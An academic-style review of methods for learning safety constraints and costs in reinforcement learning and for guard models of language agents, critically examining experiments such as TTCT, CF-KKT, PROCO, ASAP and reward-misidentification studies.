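Both sides of this difference are predictions, so the loss doesn't identify which steps are dangerous. If the predicted total is 0.6, the loss is zero whether the first three steps have costs of 0.05, 0.50 and 0.05 or 0.20 each. RCI's requirement that costs add up to a run's label also allows the total to be divided among steps in different ways. If TTCT assigns more cost to lava than to floor, it must be because of the vectors and similarities that the layer receives.

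The complete cost rule is

$$\hat c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}_t(\tau,y) \ge \beta,\\ \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(F^c(e_t H_t, L)\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is the similarity above which TTCT counts the rule as broken.

*From Text to Trajectory* shows these costs over a longer run with the lava-then-grass sentence. The agent first crosses grass, and the similarity stays below $\beta$. It touches lava at steps 7 to 9, which have relatively high costs. At steps 13 to 15 it walks over ordinary floor towards grass, and small costs gradually rise. When it steps on grass again, the similarity passes $\beta$ and the cost is 1. The costs for lava fit the rule well, since touching lava makes grass dangerous. Walking towards grass does not break the rule, so the costs on the floor are a forecast, like RCI's rising costs near traffic.

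Another example is harder to interpret because the costs could reflect either the damage from each terrain or the agent's remaining health. The agent has 20 health points and loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass, while water restores 1. Dong and colleagues observe that TTCT assigns a higher cost to lava at steps 13 and 14 than to grass at steps 3 to 5, and conclude that it distinguishes between the two amounts of damage. However, the agent had fewer points left when it reached the lava, and they also report that costs rise as the agent gets closer to violating the constraint. A run with lava first and grass later would separate the two explanations.

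With a limit of eight lava contacts, the cost is highest at the eighth, so it is concentrated around the limit, as in TraCeS. But users can change the sentence in TTCT, and a new number could move the peak if TTCT had learned what the number means.

### What policies learned from these costs

To create the data, Dong and colleagues let a random policy explore each environment. A program then analysed the runs and described them with predefined templates. This produced more than 200 constraints of four types.

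| Type | Example | What decides a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Touch water fewer than three times | A count |
| Sequential | No water after grass | The order of events |
| Relational | Stay at least 0.25 units from the hazard | A distance |
| Mathematical | Survive with 20 health points | A total of unequal losses and gains |

The policies trained in two environments. One is a version of the HazardWorld grid, and the other is SafetyGoal, in which a simulated robot drives to a target among vases and hazards. A violation ends the run, and the true cost is 1 at that step and 0 at every earlier step.

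Each policy receives the sentence and a summary of the run so far. These inputs come from a second copy of the encoders, which continues to learn during policy training. The copy that computes the cost stays frozen, so the policy cannot lower its cost by changing those encoders.

The table compares policies trained on the true cost, on costs from TTCT without the layer that assigns costs to earlier steps, and on costs from the full system. CPPO-PID and FOCOPS are constrained algorithms, like PPO-Lagrangian. Each entry gives the average reward, then the share of runs with a violation.

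| Environment and algorithm | True sparse cost | TTCT without earlier costs | Full TTCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.71; 61% | 2.57; 56% | 2.70; 28% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 2.00; 40% | 2.00; 52% | 2.01; 28% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 1.53; 58% | 0.79; 43% | 1.52; 48% |
| SafetyGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22; 26% | −0.62; 35% | 0.23; 19% |
| SafetyGoal, CPPO-PID | 0.35; 35% | −0.08; 29% | 0.36; 11% |
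| SafetyGoal, FOCOPS | −0.63; 41% | −0.63; 23% | 0.02; 10% |

The full system had fewer violations than training on the true cost in all six comparisons. Its reward was about the same in five and higher in the sixth. The gap for FOCOPS on the grid was smaller than the variation between training runs.

A learned cost can work better than the true cost in these experiments because the true cost arrives too late to prevent the violation. Averaged over the six rows, the violation rate was 44 per cent with the true cost, 40 per cent with TTCT's violation signal alone and 24 per cent with the full system. TTCT's detector was therefore about as useful for training as the true signal, and most of the further improvement came from assigning costs to earlier steps. A comparison with true costs spread over earlier steps would show how much of that improvement requires TTCT.

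The policies were still not very safe in absolute terms. On the grid, even the best one broke its rule in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 88 per cent for an agent that ignored costs. Each run drew its sentence at random from the same pool of constraints, so these results show how well a policy can learn to obey familiar rules.

### What was new in the tests of TTCT

#### The split between training and test pairs

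Dong and colleagues randomly assigned 80 per cent of the run–sentence pairs to training and 20 per cent to testing. This split keeps the test pairs out of the training data, but not the sentences in them. If a sentence occurs in ten pairs, the chance that all ten end up in the test set is about one in ten million, so almost every test sentence was probably in the training data with other runs. A run that violates several sentences can also appear in both sets.

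A good score on such a test still shows that TTCT can detect whether another run breaks a familiar rule, even when the answer depends on a count or on the order of events. One model handles four types of rule, and nobody has to mark the dangerous squares, which POLCO's training requires. That could be enough for a site whose rules don't change.

The score cannot show that TTCT uses the meaning of the sentences. If each of the 200 or so sentences were replaced with an arbitrary code, so that "After you touch lava, don't step on grass" became "rule 117", a model could still learn from the training runs what violates each rule and pass the same test. But it would have no way to interpret a code that was not in the training data.

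#### How much an accuracy of 98 per cent means

*From Text to Trajectory* reports an accuracy of 0.98, a recall of 0.9824 and a precision of 0.8079. Recall is the share of violations that TTCT detects, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Together, the three figures imply how common violations were in the evaluation. If $q$ is their share of all pairs, TTCT misses $(1-0.9824)q$ of the pairs and raises false alarms on $0.9824q(1/0.8079-1)$. These errors must add up to 0.02:

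$$q\left[(1-0.9824) + 0.9824\left(\frac{1}{0.8079}-1\right)\right] = 0.02, \qquad q \approx 0.080 .$$

So about 8 per cent of the pairs were violations, or between 6 and 10 per cent allowing for rounding in the accuracy. A program that always answered "no violation" would be about 92 per cent accurate.

In 10,000 pairs, there would be about 796 violations. TTCT would detect 782 of them, miss 14 and raise 186 false alarms. It makes a quarter as many errors as the program that always predicts no violation, which is a substantial improvement but much less striking than an accuracy of 98 per cent. Its high recall is a better sign than its accuracy, because always predicting no violation gives a recall of zero. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on how common violations are, was 0.98, meaning that a random violating pair has a higher similarity than a random non-violating one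 98 per cent of the time.

Precision depends on how common violations are, and they become rarer as a policy learns to obey. TTCT wrongly flags about 2 per cent of non-violating pairs. If that rate and the recall stayed the same while violations fell to 1 per cent of pairs, only a third of the flagged pairs would be actual violations.

False alarms can also accumulate over a run, because the cost rule checks for a violation after every step. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which studies a similar check for software agents, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ independent checks as $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of a false alarm in each check. With $p = 0.02$, that is 26 per cent for 15 checks and 64 per cent for 50. The true figure for TTCT is probably lower, because successive checks cover nearly the same history and tend to give the same result. The rewards in the policy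 experiments suggest that false alarms did little harm there.

#### A wall made of familiar lava

The experiment that Dong and colleagues call zero-shot uses another grid task, LavaWall. A wall of lava with a single opening divides the grid, and the agent must collect a reward on the far side without touching the lava. They trained a new policy in this task using the TTCT cost learned on the original grid, which they kept frozen. The new policy's violation rate was low and comparable to that of a policy trained on the true cost.

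This is good evidence that the frozen cost works in a new layout. There, the agent has to pass close to a continuous barrier, whereas the original grid had lava, water and grass in various places. If TTCT had learned to penalise a particular arrangement of tiles, the new policy would probably have done worse.

Dong and colleagues describe LavaWall as having different hazards from the original grid, but lava was one of the three hazards in training. LavaWall therefore puts a familiar hazard in a new region. Lava is also the only thing to avoid there, so a cost that always penalised lava, regardless of the sentence, would work just as well. A better test of whether the cost depends on the sentence would include grass and water too, and change the sentence between runs.

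#### Rules that TTCT has never met

A natural next step would be to test TTCT on held-out combinations of materials. With three materials, there are six rules of the form "after touching one, don't touch another". Training could use five of them and leave out "After lava, don't touch grass". TTCT would still learn about lava as a trigger from "After lava, don't touch water", and about grass as a danger from "After water, don't touch grass". It would be more likely to apply the missing rule correctly if it had learned the two roles separately than if it had memorised each sentence as a unit.

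A similar test could vary the number in the rule. A model trained with limits of three and five contacts could be tested on a limit of four, using runs that stop at four contacts and runs that go on to a fifth. This would also show whether the timing of the warning changes with the number in the sentence.

Generalising to a new material is harder. The word "mud" appeared in BERT's earlier training, and BERT may represent it as similar to "water". But the grid represents materials by codes, and nothing in TTCT's training would connect the code for mud with the word. A fair test would need observations that include some information about what mud is, such as descriptions or images. Without that information, failure would be little evidence of how well TTCT interprets sentences. TTCT might fail even with it, since the language-conditioned safety filter for a robot arm had such information and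 still did much worse on new objects.

### Turning the run into text as well

Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, describe a 2026 system called SMALL that could avoid the problem of unfamiliar codes. A rule-based program turns each agent's observation into a description such as "hazard zones 3 m to the north". A language model shortens the constraint, and an encoder turns the constraint and the description into vectors. Another language model reads both texts and gives a verdict $v$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The cost is

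$$\hat c = v \cdot \max(0, d),$$

where $d$ is larger when the two texts are more closely related in meaning. In experiments with grids, simulated robots and highway traffic, SMALL reduced violations and kept task performance comparable to that of standard methods.

Unlike a code, a description can name a material that was absent from the encoder's training. But SMALL bases its verdict on the agent's current observation, so it could apply "after lava, no grass" only if the description recorded the earlier contact with lava. The cost is also zero whenever the verdict is "no violation", so the agent gets no warning as it approaches a violation. TTCT handles both problems better.

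#### Guards for language agents

Language agents are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. Records of their runs are largely text, so a pretrained model can read both the rule and the run as text. Researchers train *guard models* to take both and judge whether the run breaks the rule. These studies have changed the rules between training and testing more than TTCT did, but the guard models' verdicts are not costs for reinforcement learning.

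In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 59,997 pairs from 733 runs on simulated websites and 2,195 written policies. A policy in this literature is a rule for the agent, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without confirmation. In the standard test, no run appears in both training and test data. Their guard model, PolicyGuard-4B, was 90.1 per cent accurate.

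PolicyGuard-4B's accuracy is lower than TTCT's 98 per cent mainly because violations are much rarer in TTCT's evaluation. In PolicyGuard-4B's evaluation, 42.4 per cent of the pairs are violations, so always answering "no violation" would score only 57.6 per cent. PolicyGuard-4B makes 77 per cent fewer errors than that strategy, and TTCT makes about 75 per cent fewer than the same strategy would on TTCT's data.

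A stricter test holds out one of five domains, such as the map site or the shopping site. Each policy came from a run in one domain and applied only there, so holding out a domain also holds out its policies. Average accuracy was 90.8 per cent on the missing domain, compared with 93.3 per cent on the domains used in training. This is the strongest result here for new written rules. However, one language model drafted all the policies, so those from different domains may resemble each other. The labels are also imperfect, as human annotators agreed with 89.8 per cent of a sample.

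Most of PolicyGuard-4B's errors were missed violations, often of rules that depend on a running total. For example, an agent can buy several items that are each permitted but together exceed a spending limit. This guard therefore also has difficulty counting over a run, even though it can read the rule.

The base rate could also explain one of the benchmark's more surprising results. Wen and colleagues cut runs that contained a violation to their first few steps and relabelled them. PolicyGuard-4B scored 91.0 per cent after one step but only 81.9 per cent after five. Wen and colleagues suggest that the first action often reveals what the agent intends. But Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model that missed most violations in complete runs, scored 90.9 per cent after one step and 56.9 per cent after five. One would expect this pattern if few runs contained a violation after one step, because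 "no violation" would then usually be the right answer.

The AdaptiveSafety dataset, introduced in *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder for a guard to score well without using the rule. It includes examples of the same run under different policies, and of different behaviour under the same policy. If one policy allows sending a document and another forbids it, a guard that uses only the run must get one of the two cases wrong. Half the test examples are violations, so a guard that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent.

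They also tested their guards on DynaBench, a separate collection of rules with nearly equal numbers of violations and non-violations. DynaGuard is a guard from the DynaBench project, and GPT-5.2 is an older general-purpose model. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 82.6% | 51.4% |
| AdaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 89.5% | 76.8% |
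| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |

Each specialised guard does much worse on the other collection. The smallest AdaGuard model falls from 82.6 per cent to almost exactly chance, so its good score on familiar material did not predict how it would handle other rules. GPT-5.2 beats both larger guards on the collection they were not built for. For unfamiliar rules, general reading ability seems to matter more than practice with a particular dataset.

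The drop may not come entirely from the rules, because the kind of record also changes. AdaptiveSafety consists largely of records of agents using tools, whereas DynaGuard focuses on conversation. Feng and colleagues themselves say that the DynaBench result does not establish zero-shot transfer. *UniGuard* (2026) separates training and test rules more cleanly. Its main training data contains no written policies, so the policies in both DynaBench and Wen and colleagues' benchmark are new to it.

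A good verdict on a recorded run also does not guarantee safe behaviour. Wen and colleagues used PolicyGuard-4B in a simulation to check a web agent's actions before they took effect. The share of tasks the agent completed without breaking a policy rose from 10.2 to 16.3 per cent. The guard stopped some forbidden actions, but the agent still had to find a permitted way to finish the task.

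## Learning a constraint without seeing it violated

TTCT and the guard models learn from runs that break rules. Many archives contain no such runs, because the people who collect robot data intervene before anything goes wrong. These archives don't show whether a missing behaviour is forbidden or was just never done, as with the aisles that the delivery expert had no reason to use.

In a small grid example from Chou and colleagues, 256 sets of unsafe cells were consistent with four demonstrations, because each of the eight cells that no demonstration had visited could be either safe or unsafe. Adding the lower-cost trajectories that the expert had not chosen cut the number to three.

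Two methods from 2026 use a learned model of the dynamics to generate imagined alternatives, called counterfactual trajectories. When the expert passes up a more rewarding alternative, CF-KKT treats this as evidence that a rule forbids it. PROCO takes the rule from a written description and uses the learned model to work out what leads to a violation.

### CF-KKT: the constraint that explains the expert's choice

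Zhang, Chou and Chiu published the CF-KKT method in October 2026 in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. It assumes that the reward is known and that the expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows. The method first trains a network on the expert's demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then looks for a constraint that would make the demonstrations optimal.

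The method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimisation problem normally has to satisfy. They mean that either no small change to the solution would increase the reward, or a constraint blocks every change that would.

Suppose a robot on a line earns $r(x) = -(x-10)^2$, so it would like to stand at 10, but the expert stops at 6. The slope of the reward there is 8, so moving further would pay. If the expert is optimal, something must forbid it. Write the constraint as $c(x) = x - \theta \le 0$, where $\theta$ is the unknown limit. The conditions are

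$$-r'(x) + \lambda c'(x) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad c(x) \le 0, \qquad \lambda\, c(x) = 0 .$$

The slope condition gives $\lambda = 8$. Since $\lambda$ is not zero, the last condition requires $c(6) = 0$, so the limit is 6. If the expert had instead wanted to stand at 4 and done so, the slope would be zero, so $\lambda$ could be zero too, and the limit could be anywhere from 4 upwards.

*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) had already used these conditions to infer constraints for motion planning.

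If the form of the constraint is known, a single demonstration can be enough to learn it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simulated cheetah and an ant that had to stay above a position of −3. They estimated the limit as −2.98 for the cheetah and −2.05 for the ant, whose demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well. The ant's estimate is too strict, so obeying it would still satisfy the true constraint.

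#### The loss terms

Usually nobody knows the form of the constraint, so CF-KKT represents it by a network $\hat c(x,u)$ that should be positive for forbidden states and actions and at most zero for permitted ones. On the expert's steps, the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KKT}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\lVert\nabla \hat L_t\rVert^2 + 10\max(\hat c,0)^2 + 0.01\,(\tilde\lambda\hat c)^2 + 0.1\,|\hat c|\Big].$$

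Here $\hat L_t$ combines the negative reward, the constraint and the learned dynamics for one step, so the gradient term measures how far the step is from satisfying the slope condition. The term with weight 10 penalises the network for forbidding something the expert did. The term with weight 0.01 expresses the condition that $\lambda\, c$ is zero, and the last term discourages the network from placing every expert step deep inside the permitted region.

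CF-KKT sets the multiplier $\tilde\lambda$ to 100 times the sigmoid of $\hat c$ instead of solving for it. This value is 50 at the boundary and falls towards zero inside the permitted region. At the boundary in the example, a slope of 0.16 in $\hat c$ would balance the reward's slope of 8. The exact conditions link each step to its neighbours, but including those links made training unstable, so CF-KKT treats each step separately.

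These terms apply only where the expert went. To learn about other states, CF-KKT starts from a recorded state and changes the expert's next 24 actions at random. The learned dynamics predict where the changed and the original actions would lead. CF-KKT adds up the reward for each and includes an estimate of what the expert could still earn from the final state. It keeps the changed run only if its total is higher, and then minimises

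$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}} = \text{average over kept runs of}\ \max\big(m - \bar c,\ 0\big)^2,$$

where $\bar c$ is the network's average output along the run and $m$ is a margin.

On the line, the expert waits at 6, where the reward is −16 per step. CF-KKT keeps a changed run that goes to 7, because the reward there is higher, at −9 per step, and discards one that goes to 5, where the reward is −25. If the network's average output along the kept run is 0.1 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.81, and training raises the output along that run.

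Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is perfect and the dynamics and value estimates are exact, a kept run must break the rule somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have done the same. The proof does not show where the violation occurs, so CF-KKT has a credit assignment problem like that of TraCeS. CF-KKT raises the cost along the whole run. In HalfCheetah, none of the kept runs broke the position limit at the first step and 83 per cent did at the last, so the loss also penalises safe states on the way to the limit. The learned constraint may therefore include part of the backward reachable tube, which safe demonstrations cannot separate from the failure set anyway.

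### Comparison with a baseline that has seen violations

The main baseline is ICSDICE, an offline method introduced in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024). It searches recorded data for behaviour that earns more reward than the expert's, so it needs an archive that may contain violations. Both methods received 50,000 expert steps, and ICSDICE received 200,000 more from other policies. The table gives the average number of violations per 1,000-step run.

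| Task | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| BlockedAnt | Limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| BlockedHopper | Limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| HalfCheetah | Position at least −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT also earned more reward than ICSDICE on BlockedAnt and BlockedHopper, but it gave up some reward for safety on the other three tasks. On Walker, an imitation method called SMODICE had only 37.6 violations, but it earned much less reward. CF-KKT's Walker still broke the speed limit in about 7 per cent of its steps, a high rate for a rule that the expert never broke.

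Zhang and colleagues trained the constraint network without any violations, but the policies' training data did include some. They trained the policies on the archive of 200,000 steps after removing those that the learned constraint marked as unsafe. Depending on the task, between 23 and 74 per cent of those steps actually broke the rule. The experiment therefore shows that CF-KKT can learn a useful filter from safe data, but not that a robot can learn the whole task from safe data alone.

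Low violation counts do not prove that the network has learned the rule. On BlockedAnt, the network gave a randomly chosen unsafe step a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The policy may have become safe there because the filter kept it close to the expert's behaviour. Such a filter would be of little use for a new task that requires different behaviour.

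In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the network ranked 99 per cent of such pairs correctly, but the policy still had 54.3 violations per run, so a good constraint does not guarantee a safe policy either.

The two kinds of loss correct each other's errors. With counterfactuals alone, the network forbade every step in the archive, and HalfCheetah's average reward fell from 2,338 to −3. With the KKT terms alone, it permitted too much on four of the five tasks. On Ant, for example, it permitted 99 per cent of the archive's steps, while the true rule permits 77 per cent and the full method permitted 68 per cent.

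In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, Zhang and colleagues compared the learned forbidden regions with the true ones. The overlap, divided by the total area covered by either region, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. They always counted the 15 per cent of positions with the highest cost as forbidden, so these scores reflect how well each method learned the region's shape and location, but not its size. They also set the robot's speed to zero. A robot at rest can avoid an obstacle from almost anywhere outside it, so the comparison could not show whether the network had learned the tube.

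All these experiments test whether a method can recover the original constraint with the same robot and reward. Nobody has used a frozen CF-KKT constraint to train a different robot or changed the rule after training. As in the aisle example, the demonstrations also reveal little about forbidden states that the expert had no incentive to enter.

#### When the reward or the dynamics are wrong

When neither the reward nor the dynamics explains the expert's behaviour, CF-KKT infers a constraint. If the expert on the line actually wanted to stand at 6 but the assumed target was 10, CF-KKT would wrongly infer a limit at 6. It would make the same mistake if the robot could not climb a ramp at 6 but the learned dynamics model predicted that it could.

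To test the effect of an imperfect reward, Zhang and colleagues replaced the known reward formula with a network trained to reproduce its values. Violations rose from 15.3 to 89.4 on BlockedAnt and from 54.3 to 133.5 on HalfCheetah, and both of the higher figures were worse than ICSDICE's. The KKT conditions depend on the reward's gradients, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the rewards fairly accurately.

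Also training the network to match the true slopes reduced violations to 67.0 on BlockedAnt and 51.1 on HalfCheetah. But knowing the true slopes is nearly the same as knowing the reward formula. The test also covers only small errors around the correct reward, so it doesn't show what happens when the learner's reward reflects a different goal from the expert's.

For errors in the dynamics, the paper gives a theoretical bound but no experiment that varies the error. Let $\psi$ be the weights of the dynamics network and $z(\psi)$ the recovered constraint parameter together with its multipliers. Near a given set of weights $\hat\psi$,

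$$\lVert z(\psi) - z(\hat\psi)\rVert \le K\,\lVert\psi - \hat\psi\rVert + O\big(\lVert\psi-\hat\psi\rVert^2\big).$$

Small errors in the dynamics therefore cause roughly proportional errors in the constraint, but the factor $K$ depends on the problem and can be large. The bound applies only when the form of the constraint is known, so it does not cover the network version.

That version is probably more vulnerable because it needs predictions away from the demonstrations. In the five robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1, and the random changes to them have a standard deviation of 2. If the expert's action is 0, about 62 per cent of the changed actions land at one of the limits. At least 92 per cent of the kept runs contained a violation, but Zhang and colleagues checked this on predicted states, which the real dynamics might never produce. Extending the runs from 24 to 48 steps raised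 average violations on all five tasks. Accumulating prediction errors would cause such an increase, although the variation between training runs was large.

### PROCO: generating costs from a written rule

A written rule can also cover forbidden states that no expert would want to enter. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, start from such a rule and an archive of safe behaviour. Their method, PROCO, dates from May 2026 and has five steps:

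1. Seven networks learn the dynamics from the archive, and PROCO keeps the five most accurate.
2. A language model receives the rule, an explanation of the robot's observations and an instruction to be somewhat stricter than the rule. It writes a short program that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 for a safe one.
3. PROCO tests the program on 100 unsafe steps, all of which it should flag, and on the safe archive, of which it should flag 10 to 30 per cent. If the program fails, the language model receives the results and tries again, up to ten times.
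4. From recorded states, the current policy takes slightly randomised actions in the learned dynamics. PROCO keeps the predicted runs that the program flags.
5. A value function learns from the archive and these runs which states make a violation unavoidable, and an existing offline algorithm uses it to train the policy.

PROCO's value function resembles the one in AnySafe, with the sign reversed. The main difference is that PROCO assumes the next state will be the worst of those the five networks predict.

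#### Where the meaning comes in

In one task, a robot must push a box while staying more than 0.3 metres from hazards and not touching pillars. The language model's first program flagged hazards within 0.30 metres and pillars within 0.45 metres, which covered only 2 per cent of the safe archive. After feedback, the model raised the distances to 0.60 and 0.75 metres, and the program flagged 40 per cent. The model then settled on 0.45 and 0.60 metres.

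PROCO gets the meaning of the constraint from a person's description, which names hazards and pillars and states which radar readings belong to them. Irrelevant features in the archive cannot enter the program, as they could if a model inferred the rule from examples. PROCO relies on this description and on what the language model has already learned, whereas TTCT has to learn from labelled runs what its sentences refer to.

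The exact distance, however, depends partly on the archive. If the site relaxed the rule to 0.2 metres, the check would still require a program to flag at least 10 per cent of the same safe steps, which would push the distance back up. If the site required 0.60 metres, the check might reject a correct program as too strict, as it rejected the second one. The 10 to 30 per cent range would therefore have to change with the rule.

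#### Results on 17 tasks

Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with three offline algorithms and tested it on 12 navigation tasks and 5 tasks with speed limits, after removing all unsafe steps from the archives. They scaled rewards using the lowest and highest in the archive, and a reported cost of 1 means a total cost of 10 per run. They counted a task as safe if its average reported cost was at most 1, although the formal aim is zero.

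| Algorithm | Alone: reward; cost; safe tasks | With PROCO: reward; cost; safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.38; 6.99; 2 | 0.19; 1.44; 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38; 4.96; 1 | 0.11; 0.69; 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50; 10.70; 0 | 0.14; 0.60; 15 |

PROCO made all three algorithms much safer, but they lost between half and nearly three quarters of their reward. With FISOR, several robots barely performed their tasks. The car that had to push a box among pillars had a cost of 0.04 and a reward of 0.01. Much of the safety may therefore come from the robots doing very little.

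Removing parts of the method shows that the written rule alone is not enough. With FISOR, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51 without the instruction to be stricter than the rule, to 1.45 without the checks in step 3, and to 1.27 without the learned dynamics. The version without checks is the only one that uses no unsafe steps, and it was safe on 8 tasks instead of 15. The full method needs only a hundred unsafe examples, but someone still has to obtain them.

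The learned dynamics are useful only over short horizons, and PROCO predicts one step ahead by default. Predicting five steps raised the average cost to 4.41, almost entirely because of the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn. The stricter cost program compensates for the short horizon by flagging states as unsafe before the robot reaches the real boundary.

Xue and colleagues point out that the program can use only what the robot's observations contain, and that PROCO does not work with camera images. Like SMALL, the program evaluates one observation at a time, so it has the same difficulty with rules about the order of events. They tested only each task's original rule. A new rule would require a new description, a new program and a newly trained policy, and no experiment has tested this.

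### Planners that receive the constraint at deployment

Two systems from November 2026 do not learn the constraint. Both use a generative model trained on demonstrations to turn random noise into a plan or a short sequence of actions. When someone supplies a constraint, the system corrects the model's output without retraining the model.

Huang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ASAP*, express the constraint as a signed distance $h$, which is positive in the safe region, zero at its boundary and negative outside. For every point $\hat\tau$ of a proposed plan, ASAP finds the smallest correction $u$ that satisfies

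$$h(\hat\tau) + \nabla h(\hat\tau)^{\top}u\,\Delta t \ \ge\ \rho ,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the size of the generation step and $\rho$ rises to zero by the last step. If the final plan would put the robot 0.3 metres inside the pedestrian lane, $h$ is −0.3 and the correction moves that point 0.3 metres straight out. A signed distance changes by exactly one metre per metre in this direction, so the calculation is exact, and Huang and colleagues prove that all points of the finished plan are safe. The proof covers the points of the plan, not the robot's movement between them or its errors in following it.

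*CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) addresses the concern that such a correction can leave a robot with a safe but useless movement. The method moves an unsafe action sequence to the nearest safe one, adds noise and runs the model again from there, repeating this until the model itself produces a safe sequence. If the correction moved the sequence by a distance $\delta$, the new starting point is a mix of the corrected sequence, with weight $n = k/(k+\delta)$, and noise, with weight $1-n$. With $k = 50$, a correction of 10 gives 17 per cent noise and one of 50 gives 50 per cent. The extra noise after a large correction gives the model more freedom to find another route, such as passing an obstacle on the other side.

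The ASAP experiments test new constraints, unlike those with CF-KKT and PROCO. ASAP avoided two new obstacles in a maze with no loss of reward. It also obeyed tighter joint limits on a robot arm, although the task score fell once the limits were 30 per cent tighter. In 20 trials on a real robot that handed over an ice cream, it planned around a juicer that was absent from the demonstrations. Each plan took 0.04 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the safe baseline.

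CS-Pi completed a simulated shelf task without collisions in 81 per cent of runs with new obstacles, compared with 55 per cent for a single correction and 3 per cent for the unmodified model. On a real arm, CS-Pi succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and the single correction succeeded in 8, but this difference is too small to establish which is better.

Both systems need the constraint in a form a computer can measure. ASAP requires a signed distance, and CS-Pi requires a way to find the nearest safe action. This is easy for a pedestrian lane on a map, and if the site repaints the lane, someone only has to update the map. But nobody can write down a signed distance for "don't crowd people who are carrying something heavy". Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as the safe region it receives. On the real arm, that region came from a camera image taken once per run,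 so the region could be misplaced and would not follow a moving obstacle.

A learned constraint could in principle supply the missing geometry, but none of these experiments combines the two approaches. CF-KKT's network does not output a distance, so ASAP's exact calculation would not apply to it directly. A planner would also follow the learned constraint where it was wrong. For the ant that had to stay above −3, a version of ICSDICE that was given the form of the rule estimated the limit at −3.99. With that estimate, ASAP could plan a path almost one unit into the forbidden region and still satisfy its guarantee.

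## Tests that separate a rule's meaning from patterns in the trajectories

Anyone who knows that the true limit is −3 can see that an estimate of −3.99 is wrong. A learned cost that depends on the wrong feature is harder to detect, because it can agree with every label in the training data.

### Lava beside a red wall

Suppose an agent trains on grid maps where every pool of lava lies beside a red wall and there are no other red walls. The rule forbids touching lava. In each recorded run, the agent either touched lava and came near a red wall, or stayed away from both. "Touched lava" and "came near a red wall" therefore fit every label equally well.

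To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs runs with all four combinations of lava and wall. The table gives the costs that two hypothetical models might predict.

| Run | Correct verdict | Lava model | Wall model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touches lava, near a red wall | Violation | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| No lava, no red wall | Acceptable | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Touches lava, no red wall | Violation | 0.95 | 0.05 |
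| No lava, near a red wall | Acceptable | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of run, on which the models agree. The wall model makes a dangerous error when there is lava but no wall, because it lets the agent cross. Its error when there is a wall but no lava only causes a detour.

The test needs both new combinations, lava without a wall and a wall without lava. A model that assigns a cost only when lava and wall occur together would fail the first case and pass the second. A model that assigns a cost to either feature would pass the first and fail the second. A third model might add 0.45 for each feature and predict 0.50 in both cases, so its verdict would depend on the threshold. Testers should therefore record the predicted costs as well as the verdicts.

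An average score can hide these errors. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) groups test cases by their correct label and by whether the misleading feature is present, then compares the error rate in the worst group with the average. Suppose a test set has 490 runs of each familiar kind and 10 of each new kind. The wall model misclassifies only 2 per cent of all runs but every run in the worst group, a gap of 98 points.

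The same work shows the problem in an agent that uses tools. In training, factual questions came with a pair of answer tags and usually required a web search, while mathematics questions required a Python interpreter. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

The main controlled evidence comes from earlier research on rewards. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on pairwise comparisons of trajectories. They produced the trajectories by adding different amounts of random action to a skilled policy, and a program used the true reward to mark the better one in each pair. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table shows the results with 52,326 comparisons per task.

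| Simulated task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failed policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so poor policy training does not explain the failures.

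In the feeding task, most trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The true reward used the distance between the spoon and the mouth, but the learned reward used the signed difference between their positions. If positive numbers mean that the spoon is in front of the mouth, moving from 5 centimetres to 0 improves both measures, but moving on to −10 improves only the signed one. So the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

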